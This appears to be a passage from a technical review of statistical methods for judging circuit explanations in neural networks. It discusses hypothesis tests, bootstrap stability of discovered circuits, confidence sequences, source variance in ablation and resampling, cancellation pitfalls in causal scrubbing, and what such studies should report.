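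Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly perform a certain task. They applied the tests to two hand-built circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The tasks of those four were continuing repeated text (induction), working out who receives something in a sentence (indirect object identification, or IOI), naming a year later than a given one (greater-than), and completing the documentation of a computer program (docstring).

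| Test | Null hypothesis | Results for the four trained circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full network on between 40% and 60% of inputs | All four fail |
| Independence | The network's score without the circuit is unrelated to its intact score | Only induction passes |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection does more damage than removing a randomly added one over 90% of the time | Induction passes, IOI and greater-than fail, docstring is unclear |
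| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful to the network than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | IOI and greater-than pass against random circuits with 90% of the network's size, induction and docstring against those with 30% |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | All four pass against circuits from the rest of the network, three against circuits from the whole network |

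For docstring, the main text reports that the circuit passes the minimality test, while the appendix counts it among those that fail.

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence against a circuit in the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality, but evidence for it in the tests of sufficiency and partial necessity. A circuit can therefore pass the independence test because the dataset is too small to reveal a relationship. The induction circuit passed this test with a p-value of 0.669 on only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests of equivalence and independence miss a real failure.

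None of these tests draws sources at random. Most of the tasks use paired patching, and induction uses zero ablation. The randomness comes from the choice of inputs in the tests of equivalence and independence, and from the choice of random circuits or connections in the others. The calculation in those other tests treats each circuit's average score on the dataset as exact. For sufficiency and partial necessity, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, and a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass. A researcher could apply the same tests with random sources, but the p-value would also have to account for the random choice of sources.

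The choice of replacement also affected the results. For IOI and greater-than, replacing every connection in the model with activations from partner inputs did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit cannot be judged only by the damage from removing it.

### Whether a new sample gives the same circuit

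Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much circuits change when the data change. They estimate the average effect of patching each connection, over a joint distribution of inputs and altered partners, and do not test a null hypothesis. Their bootstrap resamples each input together with its partner, so it measures the combined variation of references and sources and cannot separate the two.

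In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 5% of the mean, so the average is not hard to estimate, even though Méloux and colleagues describe the variability as high. A common approximation, which estimates the effects from gradients instead of running every patch, had a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. In those cases, it would need at least four times as many pairs for the same relative precision.

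Selecting a circuit is less stable than estimating an average, because a small error can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole search on each, using three language models and three tasks. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average exceeds 0.8, or about 89% shared at equal size.

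Newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts gave much more stable circuits, with averages of 0.790 and 0.799. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. Alternatively, the bootstrap may exaggerate the instability of the search. A bootstrap dataset repeats some inputs and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a new dataset of the same size.

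Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, avoided repeated inputs by taking four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. They also changed the approximation to follow more closely how each activation changes as the input moves from the altered version to the original. Across four models and three tasks, the resulting circuits were at least as stable as before, and often more stable.

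They also found that prompts with different templates can activate different circuits. On one grammar task in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no connections. Prompts from the same template are therefore not fully independent references. Suppose the reference part of the variance is 1, and differences between templates account for 0.2 of it. In an experiment with 1,000 prompts from five templates, those differences add 0.2/5 = 0.04 to the variance of the estimate. Even with fresh sources, the standard error rises from 0.05 to about 0.21, and only more templates can reduce it substantially. The experimenter should therefore bootstrap whole templates instead of single prompts.

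### Confidence intervals that allow early stopping

Researchers often check a score while an experiment is running and stop once it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval does not allow for this, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method Asiaee proposes, uses confidence sequences instead. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time.

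If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance, a bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval with a half-width of

√(log(40)/(2n)).

An interval with a half-width of 0.05 therefore requires 738 runs. The bound allows for the worst possible variation, so the interval is often much wider than necessary. A second interval, based on a series of imaginary bets against each possible value of the average, becomes narrower when the scores vary little.

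Asiaee first tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each run drew two random images and a random set of units, then replaced those units' activations on one image with their activations on the other. The run made the same swaps in a simplified network to check whether the two networks' predictions matched. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network with half of the 512 units agreed with the original 99% of the time. Establishing agreement of at least 90% took 64 runs with betting intervals and 1,141 with Hoeffding intervals. When the chance of a swap was 50%, none of the simplified networks reached 90% agreement.

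For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the runs restored activations from a matched partner prompt. A circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97.2% of the original behavior on average, and 357 runs were enough to establish that the true average was at least 95%. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% and needed 840 runs to establish the same minimum. Establishing a minimum means rejecting the null hypothesis that the true average is below it.

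These intervals assume that every run draws a new input and a new intervention. The digit experiment meets this condition by using fresh random images. The IOI experiment draws each prompt with its fixed partner, so its intervals cover only that pairing. If the runs shared a pool of ten sources, the 10,000 drops would not be independent, and the intervals would be far too narrow.

Asiaee also lets researchers draw more of the interventions that seem likely to cause failures, then weight the results to recover the original average. This didn't save runs in a comparison with five repetitions per method. Ordinary random draws took a median of 88 runs to show that a poor simplification agreed less than 70% of the time, while a method that learned from earlier failures took 118. Showing that a better simplification agreed at least 90% of the time took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 runs, respectively.

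Researchers who test many components need a further correction. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them had an average effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about seven false discoveries. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 144, so a head's estimated effect has to be at least about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The correction remains valid when the heads share the same sources, provided each standard error includes the variation from sampling those sources. Asiaee recommends either correcting for the number of components or stating clearly that the intervals for the selected ones are optimistic.

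## How variation between replacements changes the score and the verdict

For a single reference input, some replacements may leave the network's output unchanged while others reverse it. Source variance is the variance of the outcome across sources for a fixed reference. Drawing more sources gives a more precise average and a more accurate estimate of source variance, but it does not reduce that variance, which depends on the network, the reference and the source distribution.

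For the reference (0, 1) in the small network, the four possible activations give outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a variance of 1.25. For (1, 0), they give 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a variance of about 0.19. Taking more draws would not change these figures.

McGrath and colleagues replaced layer activations in Chinchilla with those from 15 other prompts. On average, the replacements brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero, but the effect varied substantially between replacements, so they concluded that resample ablation needs a reasonably large sample. A large sample helps with their outcome, the score of a word, because high and low scores offset each other in the average. If the outcome is a loss, errors in opposite directions both raise it, so drawing more sources doesn't remove the variation's effect on the average.

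### How source variance enters the loss

From here on, let Y be the number that the network outputs on a reference x with a replaced activation, let t be the target for x, and let the loss be the squared error. Let Ȳ be the average output on x over all sources. For any one source, the error is

Y − t = (Ȳ − t) + (Y − Ȳ).

Squaring this gives (Ȳ − t)², (Y − Ȳ)² and a cross term, 2(Ȳ − t)(Y − Ȳ). The factor Ȳ − t is the same for every source, and Y − Ȳ averages zero, so the cross term also averages zero. This leaves

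E[(Y − t)²] = (Ȳ − t)² + Var(Y).

The expected loss on one input is therefore the squared error of the average output plus the source variance.

Suppose the target is 0, and half the sources give an output of +1 and the other half −1. Each output has a loss of 1, so the average loss is 1. The average output matches the target, so all of this loss is source variance. An experimenter who averages the outputs before calculating the loss gets a loss of 0.

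Mean ablation averages even earlier, before the activation enters the rest of the network, so its result depends on what the later layers do with an average activation. The table compares two networks that both output +1 or −1. In the first, the activation m is +1 or −1, and the network outputs m. In the second, m is 0 or 4, and the network outputs max(0, m − 2) − 1.

| What the experimenter averages | Loss if the output is m | Loss if the output is max(0, m − 2) − 1 |
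|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Activations (mean ablation) | 0 | 1 |

In the network with the threshold, the mean activation is 2, which gives an output of −1, the same output as an activation of 0. So mean ablation gives the same result as averaging the outputs in one network but not the other.

A mean activation may also be a value that the network never produces, in which case training has not constrained how the network responds to it. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that happens to output larger numbers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would improve the model's predictions on data where they are usually too low and worsen them on data where they are usually too high, so the component would seem to matter in both cases.

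Another disadvantage of averaging the outputs first is that the score depends on the number of sources. With K independent sources, the source variance adds Var(Y)/K to the expected loss. In the example with +1 and −1, the expected loss is 1 with one source and 0.1 with ten. Averaging the losses instead gives an expected loss of 1 in both cases.

The same issue arises with log loss, the usual loss for language models, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If two sources lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, but averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

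### Whether the variation should count

Redwood's researchers want the score to include the variation, since they chose resampling to remove a component's information about the input while keeping its variation.

Li and Janson disagree in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, arguing that replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the reference input, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a resampled activation can make later layers compute as if the model had received the source input. Their alternative, optimal ablation, sets the component to the constant that minimizes average loss.

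The best constant never gives a higher average loss than plain resampling. Let g(m) be the average loss over all references when the component is set to m. The best constant gives the minimum of g, while plain resampling gives the average of g over the component's activations, which cannot be lower. Since neither replacement carries any information about the reference, Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing.

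If a network outputs the activation and the loss is the squared distance from the intact output, this difference equals the source variance. Setting the component to its mean, which is also the best constant here, gives a loss of Var(M). Resampling adds a source variance of Var(M) and doubles the loss. Li and Janson found a larger gap on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, where, for the median component, optimal ablation did 17.7% as much damage as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

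The choice can therefore determine whether an explanation passes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

Li and Janson's argument is convincing if the question is how much the network needs a component's information. But a researcher who claims that a component represents only φ is claiming that the activations from all inputs with the same φ are interchangeable. If those activations lead to different outputs, the claim is wrong, and replacing them all with one constant would hide the evidence.

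### A score worse than a constant guess

Redwood's full hypothesis about the parenthesis checker recovered 72% of the loss. The intact network's loss was 0.0003, the loss with shuffled labels was 4.30, and the scrubbed loss was 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of

−(0.26 log 0.26 + 0.74 log 0.74) = 0.573.

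This is less than half the scrubbed loss. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would recover 87%.

The scrubbed network has a higher loss than a constant guess because it stays confident after resampling. Log loss is very high for confident mistakes, which a constant guess never makes. A network that puts 99.9% on its answer has a loss of 6.9 whenever it is wrong. If it is wrong 18% of the time, as the scrubbed parenthesis checker was, its average loss is about 1.24.

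One of the researchers pointed out the comparison in a comment and said that they probably should have included it. The researcher still defended the result as meaningful, because scrubbing preserves variance and the network is very confident. The researcher expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's output, fitted to minimize loss, would do much better than a constant guess.

The accuracy figures support this defense. The scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74%. Someone who kept the scrubbed network's answers but gave each a probability of 82% would have a loss of

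−(0.82 log 0.82 + 0.18 log 0.18) = 0.47,

which beats the constant guess. The scrubbed network does retain information about whether a string is balanced.

Another commenter did not object to such evaluations but thought that, without very extensive justification, outsiders would not care about results worse than a constant guess. The percentage is hard to defend as a measure of understanding, since a guess that ignores the string scores 15 points higher. Measured by accuracy, with the 61% accuracy for shuffled labels as the baseline, the same hypothesis recovers 54%.

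### Wrong explanations that recover everything

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues tested the method on small artificial graphs. They had built each graph, so they knew the correct explanation and could check whether wrong ones scored worse.

The first test used a graph that added four random digits from 0 to 9 in a fixed order. Each of the 24 possible orders was a hypothesis, scrubbed with 10,000 resamples. The correct hypothesis had a squared error of 0. Swapping the first two digits the graph added made no difference, since their sum is the same. Other changes raised the error, with larger errors for hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

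Shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2, close to the exact value of 66. Half of that 66 is the variance of the correct sums, and half is source variance. Always guessing the average sum, 18, would give an error of 33 and recover half the loss.

The method did less well on a graph that makes mistakes. Each input is two bits, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The graph always outputs the first bit, so it is right on half the inputs. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Scrubbing takes the output from a source with the same second bit as the reference, so the source's first bit is random.

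| Input | Label | Intact output | Intact loss | Scrubbed outputs | Average scrubbed loss | Source variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss rises on two inputs and falls on two, and the average stays at 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. They measured 0.51 in their run and attribute the difference to sampling. They describe the result as 100% of the loss recovered, but the usual formula gives 0/0 here, because shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.5.

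Averaging the outputs first would be even more misleading. The average output is 0.5 on every input, so the squared error is 0.25 and the false hypothesis would seem to halve the loss.

In their other example, a false hypothesis does better than chance. Each input is three digits followed by a last element that is +1 or −1. The label is the sum of all four numbers, but the graph adds 2 to the correct sum, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element does not matter. Replacing it with the last element of a random input changes nothing in half the runs. In a quarter of them, −1 replaces +1 and the error falls to 0. In another quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is therefore still 2. With shuffled labels it was 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

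Squared error would have revealed a problem, because the squares 0, 4, 4 and 16 average 6, compared with 4 for the intact graph. The hypothesis would still recover 96%. It is nearly right, since the last element contributes only 1 of the 25.75 units of variance in the sum. The XOR hypothesis omits the only bit that the graph uses, but squared error does not reveal this, because 0 and 1 are their own squares.

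Cancellation can occur only if the network makes mistakes. A network with zero loss on every input cannot improve on any of them, so no improvement can offset the harm done by swaps. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise caution with models that perform poorly on a task, and recommend looking at individual inputs instead of an average. Redwood's researchers told them that Redwood had started to do this.

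One of the method's developers replied that causal scrubbing is best understood as computing a prediction. If the hypothesis is true, making all the permitted swaps should leave the average outcome unchanged. Some false hypotheses pass because their predictions can still be true. The developer regretted that the original post had called causal scrubbing a test of hypotheses. On this view, a failed prediction still counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one is informative only to the extent that it was unlikely to succeed by accident.

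### Checking the output on every input

The XOR hypothesis also implies the stronger prediction that permitted swaps don't change the output, which is false. If they didn't, the output on a given reference would be the same for every source, and the source variance would be zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes causal scrubbing as requiring that the output itself not change. This requirement applies to every input, like the sharp null in epidemiology, so increases and decreases cannot cancel. The source variance is 0.25 on all four inputs in the XOR case and 1 on every input in the sum with the offset.

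If the reference may serve as its own source, zero source variance also means that every permitted source gives the intact output. If the experimenter excludes the reference, every source could give the same output and that output could still differ from the intact one, so the experimenter also needs to compare the two.

Looking at the loss on each input is a weaker check, but it is enough to detect both of the false hypotheses above. In the sum with the offset, for instance, the average error falls from 2 to 1 when the reference's last element is +1 and rises to 3 when it is −1. But if the last element could also be 0, then on a reference where it is 0 the sources would give errors of 1, 2 and 3. These average 2, so the loss on that input would seem unchanged.

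A commenter suggested taking the absolute change in loss for each run before averaging. This would reveal the change on that reference but miss swaps that change the output without changing the loss. For example, if the target is 0, outputs of +1 and −1 have the same loss although they are opposite answers.

Other commenters proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the intact ones. A language model outputs a list of probabilities, so the experimenter can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one such list is from another. The experimenter can also keep the original loss function but use the intact output as the target. With squared error, the result is the squared distance between the average scrubbed output and the intact output, plus the source variance.

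An exact zero is hard for a trained network to reach, so it helps to scale the source variance. One option is to divide its average by the variance of the intact output across the dataset, which is the source variance from replacing the whole output at random. In the XOR case, the ratio is 0.25/0.25, or 100%, so the second bit accounts for none of the variation in the output. In the sum with the offset, the ratio is 1/25.75, or about 4%.

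This ratio may add little for a network without errors. In the earlier network that checks whether either of two digits exceeds 3, the hypothesis with the wrong threshold for component A gives a ratio of 40% and recovers 60% of the loss. The ratio is most useful when the network makes mistakes and its answers can change without a visible effect on the average loss.

An experimenter could look for the most damaging permitted swap instead of measuring the spread. In the XOR case, every reference has a source that gives the wrong answer, so the worst-case loss is 1 on every input. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that a worst-case measure would avoid cancellation, but suspected that it would be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. A single unusual source could determine the result.

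### Noise and the case for averages

Redwood's researchers considered comparing whole distributions of outputs and decided against it. Under that test, an explanation would have to account for any noise in a network's behavior to pass. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a full explanation.

For the neuron that squares the sum of two features, resampling the interference term, 2x₁x₂, leaves the average loss unchanged, but the source variance is 4 on every input. A researcher who required zero source variance would reject an explanation that correctly identifies both features.

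The two standards test different claims. The interference contributes nothing to the network's performance, and average loss is the right measure of that, but the interference does affect the output, as the source variance shows. Before scoring a hypothesis, researchers should specify whether it claims no contribution to performance or no effect on the output.

One commenter argued that even harmless noise deserves attention, because researchers usually want an explanation that also holds on other data. A rule that doesn't affect the average loss on one dataset may be crucial on another, where a previously harmless memorized pattern may also ruin performance. In the XOR graph, for example, the false hypothesis passed on all four inputs. On just 00 and 10, the first bit is always the correct answer, so the intact loss is 0, but scrubbing the same hypothesis gives a loss of 0.5.

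Comparing outputs does not catch every mistake either. A reply in a discussion of Redwood's choice of metric gave the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components. An explanation that includes only one of the positive components gives the correct output but omits the other two. If those two share a source, as they do under Redwood's default, they always cancel and the source variance is zero. Drawing a separate source for each would expose the omission.

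The same reply said that an explanation scoring well on one metric and badly on all the others has probably been fitted to that metric. An earlier reply noted that researchers can choose which behavior to explain. For example, someone who wants to know why a model's output follows a sine curve should measure the output's distance from the curve, not its error against labels that happen to be zero.

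### What to report

Two networks with the same average score can behave quite differently, so a published score needs some information alongside it:

- The results for individual inputs, or at least for the main groups. When Redwood scrubbed the input to head 2.1 of the parenthesis checker one position at a time, the average loss was 0.97. The loss on balanced strings was 3.61, so these strings, about a quarter of the data, produced nearly all of it.
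- The spread over sources for each input, kept separate from the standard error of the average.
- The metric, together with its value for the intact network, for shuffled labels and for the best constant guess.
- The order of averaging, and the number of sources per input if the experimenter averaged the outputs before calculating the loss.

Results for individual inputs should be reported as raw differences, because percentages can be misleading at that level. Wu and colleagues used a normalized score, on which lower is better, to measure how far circuits departed from the full model on each input. On one input, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.267, while a larger circuit scored about 80. They showed that such extreme scores do not mean a dramatic difference in behavior, and they also measured the gap without normalizing it. Loss recovered has the same weakness, because the intact and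 baseline losses may be almost equal on a given input.

Measuring the spread requires at least two sources per reference. One fresh source for each reference is usually the most efficient way to estimate an average, but it cannot show whether another source would have given a different output. With two independent draws, Y₁ and Y₂, the quantity

(Y₁ − Y₂)²/2

has an expected value equal to the source variance. The product (Y₁ − t)(Y₂ − t) has an expected value of (Ȳ − t)², the squared error of the average output. Two draws are too few to say much about a single input, but averaging both quantities over 1,000 references can show how much of the loss comes from disagreement between sources. To identify the particular inputs on which sources disagree, the experimenter needs more draws for each of them.

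The report should also state the source distribution, because a low source variance means little if the sources never differ in the relevant respect. In one programming task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for example, both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations within a pair cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name, however many pairs the experimenter runs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates every circuit together with a rule that specifies which activations to replace and where the replacements come from.
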